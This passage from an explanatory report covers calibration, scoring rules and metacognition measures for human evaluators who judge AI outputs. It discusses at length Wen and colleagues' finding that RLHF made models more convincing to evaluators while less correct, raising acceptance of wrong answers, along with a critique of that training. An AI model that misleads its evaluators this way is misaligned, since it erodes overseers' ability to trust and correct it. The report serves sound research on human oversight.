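| Consultancy with a person | 96 | 74% | 0.17 |
| Debate between AI models | 87 | 78% | 0.16 |
| Consultancy with an AI model | 76 | 80% | 0.17 |

Judges were overconfident in all four conditions when they stated more than 90% confidence. In debates between people, they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. Below 90%, they tended to be underconfident in debates between people and overconfident in consultancies with a person. The calibration error of 0.11 may differ from the others partly because of sample size, since the debates between people had the most judgements.

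The leaderboard's penalty for moderate overconfidence was small. A judge who is right 88% of the time but states 95% loses about 0.05 points on average, the same as the penalty for one extra round. If she states 99%, she loses about 0.28 points.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which all the debaters and consultants were AI models. The judges were freelancers from a data-labelling platform who earned $35 an hour, with no reward for accuracy or confidence.

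Khan and colleagues had first tried a proper scoring rule, the quadratic rule. During training, judges saw the correct answer to each question and an overall score based on this rule. The score confused them, and many believed they should always state the highest possible confidence. The training questions were easier than those in the main experiment, so high confidence may often have scored well. Khan and colleagues then removed the score, told the judges to aim for good calibration, and had them spend one to two hours on an online calibration game. In the main experiment, the judges never learned whether they had been right.

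These judges were underconfident in debates. Part of the reason may be the scale, which ran from 55% to 95% in steps of five points, so a judge who was certain could state only 95%. The calibration training may also have made them cautious.

In the main human benchmark by Sun and colleagues, people answered the questions without AI help under the lottery rule. They were right 66% of the time and stated 70% confidence on average. When they stated 100%, they were right 81% of the time, and when they stated 50%, they were right 54% of the time. Rounding and inconsistency could produce this overconfidence at the top and slight underconfidence at the bottom, so the pattern doesn't prove that people's beliefs were biased.

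The average gap also depends on whom researchers include. Sun and colleagues left out 43 of the 588 people who finished because they had stated less than 50% confidence on at least half of their answers. Confidence below 50% makes little sense when there are only two possible answers, and may mean that the person misunderstood the scale. With those people included, average confidence was about 67% and accuracy about 65%.

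These studies differed not only in payment but also in the questions, the source of the arguments, the confidence scale, the training and the feedback, so their results don't show that flat pay makes people underconfident while scores and lotteries make them overconfident. The participants differed too. Most of Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' judges were student debaters or members of the research team, Khan and colleagues' judges were trained freelancers, and Sun and colleagues recruited from the general online pool at Prolific. Calibration also varied within each study while the payment stayed the same. For instance, Khan and colleagues' judges were better calibrated in debates than in consultancies.

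### Averages hide differences between evaluators

A calibration curve usually pools many people, who may use the same label differently. Suppose 90% of a cautious evaluator's "75%" judgements are right, but only 60% of a bold evaluator's are. If each makes half of these judgements, 75% are right overall. The label then looks perfectly calibrated, although it understates the cautious evaluator's accuracy by 15 points and overstates the bold evaluator's by the same amount. If the bold evaluator later makes most of the judgements, fewer than 75% will be right overall, even if neither evaluator changes how she uses the label.

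Real evaluators differ considerably in accuracy. The two best judges in Michael, Mahdi and colleagues' experiment judged 36 debates between people and were right in all of them. Everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time, while the overall average was 84%. Khan and colleagues also found that judges differed in accuracy, confidence and calibration, though less in debates than in consultancies.

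### Researchers often choose the share of correct outputs

Experiments rarely contain a natural mixture of correct and wrong outputs. In the consultancies, experts argued for the wrong answer half of the time by design, so that guessing would always give 50% accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half of the time. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* used multiple-choice questions picked to cover the range of the models' internal confidence fairly evenly. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions and Google's PaLM 2 on 50%.

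The researchers' choice of questions affects measured calibration. Someone who knows from experience that a chatbot is right on 80% of everyday questions may reasonably start out 80% confident in its answers. If the researchers give her a set on which the chatbot is right half the time, she will look overconfident, at least until she notices that these questions are unusual. A calibration curve therefore describes how evaluators performed on one set of outputs, and they may perform differently on the outputs people see in ordinary use.

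### Correcting the labels

The simplest correction replaces each confidence label with the share of judgements given that label that were right. For the invented evaluator with 200 judgements, 50%, 75% and 100% become 55%, 65% and 85%. This lowers her Brier score on the same judgements from 0.205 to 0.192. To find out whether the correction works, researchers should fit it on some judgements and test it on others, because chance errors in the sample can make it look better than it is on the judgements used to fit it.

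If evaluators report confidence on a continuous scale, researchers can correct it with a formula. *Temperature scaling* converts the stated probability into odds, raises the odds to the power 1/T, and converts the result back into a probability. Researchers choose the T that best fits the gold labels. If T is 2, a stated 90% has odds of 9 to 1, the square root gives 3 to 1, and the corrected confidence is 75%. A T above 1 moves confidence towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves it away. *Platt scaling* adds a second adjustable number, which can also shift all the probabilities up or down. A stated 100% has infinite odds, so researchers first have to replace it with something like 99%.

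Correcting each evaluator's stated confidence separately would account for differences between people, but it takes many gold labels. If it takes 80 judgements to measure the accuracy of one confidence level to within about 10 points, ten evaluators using five levels each need 4,000 judgements. Temperature scaling estimates only one number per evaluator, so it can work with fewer if the evaluator's errors roughly fit the formula.

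A corrected label estimates how often such judgements are right, but it doesn't show what the evaluator believed. If a stated 75% is corrected to 65%, she may have believed 75%, or she may have believed 65% and exaggerated because it paid better. The difference matters if the client changes the bonus, because an exaggerator's labels will probably change and a sincere evaluator's may not.

### Why a correction may fail for another model

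Even with the same evaluators and the same bonus, a correction may stop working when the outputs change. Suppose evaluators mark 60% of a model's correct outputs and 20% of its wrong outputs "correct, 75%". If s is the share of outputs that are correct, then the share of these labels that are right is

0.60s / [0.60s + 0.20(1 − s)].

Suppose evaluators give the label "75%" to 60% of a model's correct outputs and 20% of its wrong ones. If half of the outputs are correct, the share of outputs with that label that are correct is 0.30 / 0.40, or exactly 75%, so the label is perfectly calibrated. If a more persuasive model gets the same label for 40% of its wrong outputs and nothing else changes, that share falls to 60%. The share can also change if the original model faces tasks of a different difficulty, because more or fewer of its outputs may be correct.

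| Model and tasks | Outputs that are correct | Correct outputs with the label | Wrong outputs with the label | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| More persuasive model | 50% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Original model, harder tasks | 20% | 60% | 20% | 43% |
| Original model, easier tasks | 80% | 60% | 20% | 92% |

On the harder tasks, most of the outputs marked "correct, 75%" are wrong because there are now four wrong outputs for every correct one. Evaluators still recognise correct and wrong outputs exactly as well as before.

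If only the share of correct outputs has changed, researchers can adjust for it without new gold labels. On the harder tasks, evaluators use the label on 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.80 = 28% of outputs. Working backwards, the share of correct outputs must be

(0.28 − 0.20) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 20%,

and the formula then gives the right answer of 43%.

But the same adjustment makes the label less accurate with the more persuasive model, because the calculation counts the effect of persuasiveness as correctness. Evaluators use the label on half of the model's outputs, so the calculation gives (0.50 − 0.20) / 0.40, and researchers would conclude that 75% of the outputs are correct. They would then correct the label from 75% to 90%, when only 60% of the labels are right.

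Afrin and Shihab tested a more refined version of this adjustment, using AI models as judges. It helped on artificial data in which only the share of correct answers had changed. But when they applied a correction from one kind of task to another and adjusted it this way, the Brier score was worse than with no correction in 49% of cases. They also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new outputs without gold labels for some of them, unless it assumes something about how the judge's scores relate to correctness on those outputs. Knowing the new model's accuracy isn't enough. In the example above, the original model and the more persuasive one are both correct half of the time, but outputs given the same label are correct 75% of the time for one and 60% for the other.

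A few new gold labels can help a lot. In Afrin and Shihab's main test, eight small language models stated the probability that answers were correct on eight kinds of task, including arithmetic, summarising and programming. The table shows how often correcting these probabilities made the Brier score worse.

| Correction | Fitted on 24 answers from another kind of task | Fitted on 16 answers from the new kind of task |
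|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 34% | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 13% | 9% |

The simpler method was safer when the task changed. The raw scores were poor, so almost any sensible correction could improve them a lot. With four somewhat stronger judges, Platt scaling fitted on another task made the scores worse in 55% of cases. Human evaluators may respond differently to a change of task, so these percentages are at best a rough guide for them.

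Sun and colleagues' second experiment shows that the problem also affects people. One group was overconfident by 3.7 points before seeing a language model's answer and by 8.7 points afterwards. A correction fitted on the earlier judgements would have removed less than half of the later error.

### What uncalibrated confidence is still good for

A client can use uncorrected confidence labels to choose which judgements an expert should check, because the choice requires only discrimination (how well confidence separates right judgements from wrong ones). Temperature scaling wouldn't improve the choice, because it leaves the order of the judgements by confidence unchanged.

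Clients can also set aside low-confidence judgements. When Khan and colleagues rejected judgements below 75% confidence in debates where judges only read the transcript, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of them. Their overall accuracy was 88%, so they must have been right on roughly 77% of the rejected questions. The judges were underconfident, but they were still wrong more often when they reported lower confidence.

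The cut-off for accepting answers should be set using a sample with gold labels, because 75% confidence doesn't guarantee 75% accuracy. It may also have to change if the confidence scores are corrected. Afrin and Shihab accepted answers with scores of at least 50% and kept that cut-off after correcting the scores with Platt scaling. Many scores fell below 50%, so the share of accepted answers dropped from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of the decisions rose.

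A new model can also make the reported confidence worse at ranking correct outputs above wrong ones. In the example with the label "correct, 75%", suppose a client tells correct outputs from wrong ones only by whether they have that label. The AUROC is 0.70 for the original model, regardless of task difficulty, but 0.60 for the more persuasive one.

Weighted voting can also work with imperfect confidence ratings. Khan and colleagues had between four and eight judgements for each question under each set-up. They added up the judges' confidence in each answer and chose the answer with the higher total. In a variant, they squared the confidence first, which gives more confident judges more influence. These methods raised accuracy in debates from 88% to between 95% and 98%. Adding confidence is cruder than multiplying odds, but a judge who is wrongly certain does less damage, because one vote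 can add at most 1 to an answer's total.

Confidence doesn't account for the whole gain, because a simple majority vote also improved accuracy, though by less. Each judge had read a separately generated debate on the question, so pooling the votes may have evened out weak arguments by the AI debaters as well as mistakes by the judges. Khan and colleagues leave open which contributed more.

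## Does paying the same way for every model make the comparison fair?

When the same people judge two AI models under the same bonus, their answers can help to show which model they find more convincing, but not by how much, and sometimes even the ranking is wrong. Researchers comparing the models may not care what a stated 75% means, as long as evaluators mean the same thing by it for both. However, any distortion from the bonus cancels out for only some conclusions.

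### What a shared bias leaves intact

Let b be the probability an evaluator assigns to an output being correct. If she is 80% sure that a program is wrong, b is 20%. Suppose she reports f(b), where f is the same for both models and never falls as b rises.

If evaluators held the same mix of beliefs about both models' outputs, f would turn those beliefs into the same mix of stated confidence. A difference in stated confidence that is too large to be chance therefore implies a difference in beliefs. This is true however badly f distorts the beliefs, and even if evaluators are inconsistent, as long as they are equally inconsistent about both models.

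The difference in stated confidence can also have the same direction as the difference in belief. Suppose that, for every level of belief, evaluators hold at least that level about at least as many of model B's outputs as model A's (first-order stochastic dominance). Since f never reverses the order of two beliefs, the same holds for stated confidence, and B's average stated confidence is at least as high as A's.

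Inferring beliefs from reports is harder. Reports on a five-option scale show only where beliefs fall relative to four switching points, so B might lead at all four while A leads somewhere between them. An evaluator who always claims certainty, which paid best under Wen and colleagues' programming bonus, has only one switching point, at 50%.

### What happens to the size of a difference

Under a bonus that rewards extreme reports, evaluators report 100% if they think an output is more likely to be correct than not, and 0% if they think it is more likely to be wrong. If a new version of a model raises their confidence that an output is correct from 60% to 80%, they still report 100%, but if it raises their confidence from 49% to 51%, their report changes from 0% to 100%.

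Subtracting one model's average from the other's does not remove the distortion caused by the bonus. It would if the bonus added the same number of points to every belief, because those points would cancel. If the bonus stretched all beliefs by the same factor, the difference would have the right sign but the wrong size. With any other relation between beliefs and reports, the distortion depends on where the beliefs lie, so it can differ between models. In this invented example, evaluators judge ten outputs from each model and always claim certainty.

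| Model | Beliefs that the outputs are correct | Average belief | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all ten | 60% | 100% |
| B | 95% for five, 40% for five | 67.5% | 50% |

Evaluators find B's outputs more convincing on average, but the average confidence they state is twice as high for A. Neither model leads at every level of belief, so paying the same way for both doesn't guarantee that average stated confidence will rank them in the same order as average belief.

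Economists have argued about a similar problem in surveys of happiness. In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, Bond and Lang (2019) ask when answers such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy" reveal which of two groups is happier on average. Without further assumptions, researchers using three categories can rank group A above group B only if nobody in A chose the lowest category, nobody in B chose the highest, and A's share in the highest category is at least as large as B's share in the middle one. In an online appendix, *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales: Empirical Results* (Bond and Lang, 2018), they re-examined nine well-known findings and found no data that met these conditions.

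Researchers often assume instead that happiness follows a bell curve in each group. But if the two curves have different spreads, some way of stretching the scale reverses the order of the averages. For example, suppose researchers replace each happiness value x with e^(cx), which stretches the top of the scale. If the first group has the higher mean (μ₁ > μ₂) but the second has the larger standard deviation (σ₂ > σ₁), the order reverses once c is greater than

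2(μ₁ − μ₂) / (σ₂² − σ₁²).

Some researchers dispute that this undermines happiness research. *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) examines how serious the threat is, and *A Happy Probability* (2024) argues that Bond and Lang's thesis is flawed.

Confidence is easier to interpret than happiness because belief has a natural unit, probability, and researchers can check how often 60% beliefs turn out to be right. But researchers see only the label an evaluator chooses, not the belief behind it. Until they know how evaluators turn beliefs into labels (the reporting function), averaging the labels has much the same problem as averaging happiness scores.

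### The same bonus can act differently on different models

Evaluators may also turn their confidence into a reported number differently for the two models, even though the payments are identical. Bond and Lang tested whether different groups of people turned their feelings into survey answers in the same way, assuming that happiness followed a bell curve or a stretched version of one. They rejected the hypothesis that the groups reported in the same way in every case they could test. One evaluator judging two models is probably more consistent than two groups of people, but several things could still change how she reports her confidence from one model to the other.

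One difference between models is style. Researchers can hide which model produced an output, but an evaluator may recognise its style. If the style makes her think the output is more likely to be correct, her belief has changed, and researchers want to measure that. But suppose she is equally sure that two programs are faulty, and marks only the untidy one "wrong, 100%" because rejecting a polished program so firmly feels riskier. Then the style has changed only the confidence she reports.

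Models' outputs can also differ in how hard they are to judge. *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024) analyses a mathematical model of simple decisions and finds that people who consider more possibilities than the experimenter assumed should use different cut-offs for high confidence. Their confidence then separates right decisions from wrong ones less well, even though their decisions are just as accurate. Something similar might happen to a student reading a tangled program if she can think of more ways it could fail.

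The same bonus can also give evaluators more reason to check one model's work than another's. Under the programming bonus, knowing the answer earned a student $4 more than guessing. If one model's programs take 8 minutes to check and another's take 16, the extra pay is worth $30 an hour for the first and $15 for the second. A student who values her time at $20 an hour would check the first model's programs and guess on the second's, marking all of them 100%.

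Evaluators also report differently with practice. Students in Danz and colleagues' experiment gave more false reports as they learned how their answers affected their chances of winning. If evaluators judged all of model A's outputs before any of model B's, they would understand the bonus better when they judged B. Researchers can prevent this by mixing the two models' outputs in random order.

### How Wen and colleagues compared their models

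Wen and colleagues compared models before and after RLHF in three set-ups. Two used reading questions, each with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such questions (the "task-specific" reward), and the other on people's preferences between chatbot replies on the website Chatbot Arena (the "general" reward). In the third set-up, a model earned a reward if its program passed the problem's two simplest tests.

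Evaluators judged outputs from both versions of a model under the same bonus. Wen and colleagues assigned the outputs at random and didn't tell evaluators which version had produced them. No evaluator saw the same question twice, because someone who had already worked out the answer would have found the second output easier to judge.

They counted false positives only on questions that both versions had got wrong. Otherwise, a model that had learned to solve the easy questions would be left with errors on hard ones, where evaluators are more easily fooled. The reading task had only two possible answers, so on these questions both versions had chosen the same wrong answer and only their arguments differed. Wrong programs can differ much more. In one pair, the program from before RLHF passed 58.1% of the official tests and the one from after RLHF passed 32.6%.

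| Set-up | Change in approval rate | Error rate, before and after RLHF | False positive rate, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The false positive rate rose by 24.1, 23.5 and 18.3 points in the three set-ups. Each set-up included roughly 100 questions that both versions had got wrong. If each output received one independent judgement, the standard error of these differences would be about 7 points, so chance is unlikely to explain any of them.

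When evaluators judged outputs from the model trained by RLHF with the task-specific reward, they were wrong more than half the time. They would have earned about 13 cents more per question by guessing at random.

Every figure in the table uses a single cut-off, counting answers above it as accepting the output and answers below it as rejecting it, so choosing 100% instead of 75% makes no difference. Under both bonuses, an evaluator who picked a side earned the most on average by picking the one she thought more likely, so the reward for exaggerated confidence gave her no reason to cross the cut-off. The programming bonus could still change the figures by discouraging "unsure", which counted as rejection. Because the same bonus applied before and after RLHF, this affects the comparison only if evaluators were more unsure about one version's outputs than the other's.

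Wen and colleagues' warning about the confidence labels does apply to their preliminary results on how many wrong outputs evaluators accepted at 75% and at 100% confidence, because those results depend on the confidence level the evaluators stated.

Wen and colleagues also checked whether evaluators had tried less hard with the trained models. Students spent an average of 558 seconds evaluating programs from the model after RLHF and 540 seconds on those from the model before it. They also wrote slightly more tests after RLHF, and the tests were more varied, so lower effort is an unlikely explanation. The check is less informative for the reading task because evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions, so time alone could not show a difference in effort.

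The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators with the task-specific reward, 76% with the general reward and 90% in programming, so a few unusually gullible people do not explain the results either. Tests that compared each evaluator's two error rates gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. The programming result comes from only ten students, but nine of them changed in the same direction, which would happen about 2% of the time if each direction were equally likely.

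### A dispute about how the models were trained

Chandna and colleagues posted a critique of Wen and colleagues' paper in December 2025 and later published a version through ICLR, the machine-learning conference where that paper had appeared. They object that Wen and colleagues claimed to study a standard form of RLHF but used code with what the critics consider major bugs. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can reward models for misleading people.

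During training on the reading task, the language model received only about the first 482 tokens of each story. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and for 88.6% of the training examples it found that they did not. The reward model received only the question, the two answers and the argument, without the story, so it could hardly tell a true argument from a false one that sounded just as good. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but has little chance of learning to be right.

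Chandna and colleagues then reran the training for one set-up, reading questions with the general reward. With roughly the original code, they got the original result: the reward rose while accuracy fell somewhat. They then made three changes:

- Both the language model and the reward model saw the full story.
- A newer language model, Llama 3.1, replaced Llama 2, which couldn't take in such long texts.
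- The language model gave its reasoning before its answer, and the reward model received more detailed instructions.

Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72%. In Wen and colleagues' original experiment, it had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but again shortened the stories and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore seems to explain why the model learned so little, but changing the language model or the instructions was enough to stop the decline. This fits poorly with Chandna and colleagues' conclusion that the missing text was entirely responsible for the decline.

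The programming set-up has milder problems. About 30% of the problem descriptions were cut off because they were too long, and the model's programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect, but they did not rerun the training. The programming reward also matched human judgement fairly well. Its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two evaluators and 0.49 between evaluators and the full set of tests.

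The online version of Chandna and colleagues' critique includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately chose flawed rewards to imitate flawed human supervision, and never rewarded or prompted the models to deceive human evaluators. They argue that cutting off long texts is common in popular training software, and that a reward model that isn't shown the story imitates people who have no time to read it. They accept that deception can fall on a spectrum between intended and unintended, but maintain that the deception was unintended.

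The comparison with hurried people is only partly convincing, because the evaluators in the study could at least look at the story for three minutes. Wen and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which judges could not read the story, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. Chandna and colleagues add that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the missing text. An appendix table lists the reward model's inputs without the story, but it also omits the story from the language model's inputs, so readers could not have learned much from it.

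Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study, and their objections do not affect its main finding. People who didn't know which version they were judging accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models than from the original ones. Equal payment, random assignment and blinding support that finding regardless of how the models were trained. But these controls can't establish that a sound training process would produce a similarly misleading model. The critique gives good reason to doubt that it would for the reading task, but less reason for programming, because nobody has yet shown that fixing the problems removes the effect.

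### Comparing labels without averaging them

To compare confidence, researchers can start by using more than one cut-off. This invented example has 100 wrong programs from before training and 100 from after. Each figure is the number of programs for which evaluators reported a given level of confidence that the program was correct.

| Confidence that the program is correct | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
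|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 20 | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| After training | 25 | 15 | 10 | 38 | 12 |

The next table shows how many programs reach each cut-off.

| Cut-off | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 25% or more | 60 | 75 |
| 50% or more | 40 | 60 |
| 75% or more | 30 | 50 |
| 100% | 15 | 12 |

The usual false positive rate, in the third row, rises from 30% to 50%. The second row counts "unsure" as acceptance and shows the same increase, so the treatment of "unsure" makes no difference here. Average confidence also rises, from about 36% to 49%, but the last row shows slightly fewer wrong programs at full confidence, so someone who cared only about confident mistakes would reach the opposite conclusion.

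If the trained model led at every cut-off, it would also have the higher average under any values assigned to the five labels, as long as those values rose from each label to the next. Researchers should also publish the whole distribution, separately for correct and wrong outputs, so that readers can apply their own cut-offs.

To measure uncertainty, researchers need a statistical model that respects the order of the labels without assuming that the steps between them are equal. Liddell and Kruschke, in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, recommend the ordered probit for this purpose. They warn that researchers who treat the labels as ordinary numbers have no sure way of noticing when this misleads them. The ordered probit assumes a hidden, continuous scale of how convincing an output seems, which four cut-points divide into the five options. The chance of a label at or below option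 k is

Φ(c_k − m − e − q),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, c_k is the cut-point above option k, and m, e and q are the effects of the AI model, the evaluator and the question. A positive m means that the trained model's outputs seem more convincing. *Ordinal Regression Models in Psychology* explains how to fit this and two other types of ordinal model with free software.

Without e and q, the invented figures from before training give cut-points of about −0.25, 0.25, 0.52 and 1.04. If training makes programs more convincing by m = 0.5, the formula predicts that 49% reach the 75% cut-off, close to the observed 50%. But it predicts that about 30% receive full confidence, and only 12% do. The highest cut-point seems to have moved up. Evaluators may have become more reluctant to write "100%" about the trained model's programs, which would mean the reporting function differs between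 the models, or their beliefs may have bunched together just below certainty. It isn't possible to tell which from the labels alone.

Bond and Lang's test of reporting functions looks for such shifts. It needs at least four categories because two cut-points fix the scale and at least one more must be free to differ. A five-option confidence scale leaves two cut-points to compare. The test depends on the assumed shape of the hidden distribution, so a failed test is a reason to avoid averages but doesn't prove that evaluators changed how they report.

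The evaluator and question effects matter because judgements by the same evaluator, or on the same question, are not independent. A cautious student may mark everything lower, and everyone may get a hard question wrong. Training may also make a model's answers more misleading to some evaluators than to others, so the analysis should let the model effect vary between evaluators. If ten students make 500 judgements, researchers learn a lot about those students but can still generalise from only ten people.

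### Measuring discrimination

A rising false positive rate can mean that evaluators find it harder to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, or that they have become readier to accept everything. To separate the two, researchers also need to know how many correct outputs evaluators accept. Signal detection theory, a standard approach in psychology, measures the ability to tell two kinds of item apart as

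d′ = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Suppose evaluators accept 70% of correct outputs and 30% of wrong ones before training, and 80% and 50% afterwards. Then d′ falls from 1.05 to 0.84. Had it stayed at 1.05, evaluators who accepted 80% of correct outputs would have accepted about 42% of wrong ones. So about 12 of the 20 points come from a greater readiness to accept, and the other 8 from poorer discrimination.

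Stated confidence adds information about how well evaluators can tell their own right judgements from their wrong ones. The AUROC from the example of Ana and Ben measures this, and psychologists call it the area under the type 2 ROC curve. To draw the curve, researchers plot the share of right judgements that fall above each possible confidence cut-off against the share of wrong judgements that do.

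*The future of metacognition research* explains that the AUROC is attractive because in principle it doesn't depend on where evaluators place their cut-offs. This holds only if they use several confidence levels. If a bonus leads every evaluator to report 100% for every judgement, the AUROC is 0.5 for every model, no matter how well evaluators can tell which of their judgements are likely to be wrong.

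The AUROC also depends on accuracy. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 measures of this kind on data from simple two-choice tasks. The AUROC rose strongly when the task became easier (Cohen's d = 2.29, where 0.8 counts as large) and moderately when Rahnev recoded the ratings to make people look more confident. In the programming task, accuracy fell from about 69% to 54% after RLHF, so a lower AUROC would be unsurprising even if students judged their own accuracy as well as before.

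A measure called *meta-d′* is designed to correct for this. It is the d′ at which an ideal observer, who uses all the available information, would produce the observed pattern of confidence. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives the M-ratio. If d′ is 1.0 and meta-d′ is 0.7, the M-ratio is 0.7, and the evaluator's confidence is less informative than it could be. In Rahnev's data, the M-ratio depended only weakly on difficulty (d = −0.18). *Measuring metacognitive performance* also finds that the M-ratio is not fully independent of accuracy.

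Few studies of AI outputs have enough data for these measures. Rahnev recommends at least 100 judgements per person. Scores from odd-numbered and even-numbered trials had an average correlation of 0.42 with 50 judgements and 0.86 with 100. The M-ratio also varied considerably from day to day, even with 400 judgements. If each program in Wen and colleagues' main comparison received one judgement, each student judged about 50 programs on average, 25 from each version.

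Rarely used labels are also a problem, because some methods need a count for every confidence level and some levels may have none. *Knowing that you know that you know?* adds 0.5 to every count, but with 25 judgements this can noticeably change the result. *metasignal* (2026), which describes software for these analyses, warns that ratio measures can become unstable with small samples or sparse categories.

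Meta-d′ also requires a choice between two alternatives, such as whether a program is correct or wrong, so it does not fit open-ended questions. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) shows that applying it to answers to open-ended questions anyway pushes the M-ratio towards 1, however good or bad the confidence ratings are.

Even with a two-way choice, the M-ratio is unreliable when evaluators can barely tell correct outputs from wrong ones, because its denominator is then close to zero. It probably can't be used for Wen and colleagues' reading task with the task-specific reward, where evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after RLHF.

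## How can a bonus reward accuracy without steering confidence?

Wen and colleagues' programming bonus made claiming certainty the best-paid choice because the 75% and "unsure" options paid so little. An employer can fix this by keeping the $9 and $1 payments at 100% confidence and using the quadratic rule to set the other amounts.

### The corrected table

| Stated confidence | Original pay, right / wrong | Corrected pay, right / wrong |
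|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9.00 / $1.00 | $9.00 / $1.00 |
| 75% | $4.00 / $2.00 | $8.50 / $4.50 |
| Unsure | $2.00 / $2.00 | $7.00 / $7.00 |

If q is the chance a student gives to the side she chooses, her average pay is now 1 + 8q dollars for claiming 100%, 4.50 + 4q for claiming 75%, and 7 for "unsure". Her average pay is highest if she switches from "unsure" to 75% when q reaches 62.5%, and from 75% to 100% when q reaches 87.5%. If she is 75% sure, she averages $7.50 by saying so and $7.00 by claiming 100%. Risk aversion would still make her a little cautious. For example, with square-root utility over this pay alone, she would switch at about 66% and 93%.

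However, the corrected table rewards effort less. A student who has no idea can click "unsure" and collect $7, so finding the answer earns her only $2 more. Under the original table, finding it earned her $4 more than guessing and claiming certainty. At nine minutes a program, the extra pay for finding the answer falls from about $26 an hour to $13.

The difference is larger for checks that leave some doubt. Suppose a few tests would leave the student 75% sure of one verdict or the other. Running them raises her average pay from $5 to $7 under the original table, but only from $7 to $7.50 under the corrected one. If the tests would leave her only 60% sure, running them adds 80 cents to her average pay under the original table. It adds nothing under the corrected one, because she would click "unsure" whether or not she ran them.

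With the quadratic rule, the employer has to double the gaps between the payments to restore the $4 premium. If the top payment stays at $9, "unsure" pays $5 and the student has to pay $7 for a confident error. If the lowest payment stays at $1 instead, the top payment rises to $17 and "unsure" pays $13.

An employer can't easily collect $7 from a freelancer, but could deduct it from her bonuses on other programs. However, promising that her total will never fall below zero could encourage her to overstate her confidence. If she has earned nothing so far and is judging her last program, a mistake costs her nothing, so she does best to claim certainty whenever she is more than about 56% sure. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) notes that, more generally, a sum of proper scores may stop being proper when the employer limits it to a minimum and a maximum.

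### The largest reward for effort

Li, Hartline and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, looked for the proper scoring rule that gives a person the strongest incentive to find out more when all payments must stay within a fixed range. If correct and wrong outputs are equally common, so that an evaluator starts at 50%, one of the best rules is a fixed bonus for a right verdict. Her expected pay is then V-shaped, lowest at a belief of 50% and rising in a straight line towards certainty on either side.

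They also prove that the effort premium cannot exceed half the payment range. The programming payments ranged from $1 to $9, so the limit is $4. A student who always claimed certainty under the original table had a premium of $4, which may be why a designer would want to discourage "unsure". But a plain bonus of $9 for a right verdict and $1 for a wrong one gives her the same premium without rewarding exaggeration.

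The quadratic rule can give a much smaller premium than the best rule. If the best rule's premium is a share c of the payment range, the quadratic rule's may be only c² of it. In the example of tests that leave a student 75% sure, the best rule gives a quarter of the $8 range, or $2, and the quadratic rule gives a sixteenth, or 50 cents. But Li and colleagues show that no single rule can do much better in the worst case if the employer doesn't know in advance how common correct outputs are.

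When correct outputs are much more common than wrong ones, a plain bonus gives evaluators less reason to check. Suppose 80% of programs are correct. A student who accepts everything unread averages $7.40 per program, and finding out whether each one is correct adds only $1.60. A check that lowers her confidence in a program from 80% to 60% adds nothing, since she accepts it anyway. Li and colleagues solve this by placing the bottom of the V at 80%. For example, an employer could pay $9 for any right verdict, $7 for rejecting a correct program and $1 for accepting a faulty one. The student then earns the most on average by rejecting every program she thinks is less than 80% likely to be correct, so even an inconclusive check can raise her pay.

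This would be awkward in a study of AI models. "Wrong" would mean "less than 80% likely to be correct", and approval rates would fall. Two models with different accuracy would also need different payment tables, so researchers could no longer say they paid evaluators the same way for both.

### Comparing the alternatives

The simplest alternative is to pay $9 or $1 for the verdict and ask for confidence without paying for it. As with Wen and colleagues' reading bonus, evaluators then have no financial reason to exaggerate their confidence or to rate it carefully. The lack of a reward for care may matter less than it seems. A review by Charness and colleagues, quoted in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024), concluded that complex payment methods had failed to outperform simply asking people what they believe.

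Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants to guess how many of an AI system's five answers were right. Those who earned nothing for accuracy guessed 2.8 on average, and those who could win $1.50 for the exact number guessed 3.2. The true average was about 2, so the paid group's average was further off. But the paid group answered earlier in the experiment, so the money may not be the reason.

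An employer who wants to pay for confidence can combine the plain bonus with the quadratic rule. Li and colleagues point out that adding even a tiny share of a strictly proper rule makes a merely proper one strictly proper. With equal shares of the two, the payments for a program are:

| Confidence in the chosen side | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.00 | $4.00 |
| 75% | $8.75 | $2.75 |
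| 100% | $9.00 | $1.00 |

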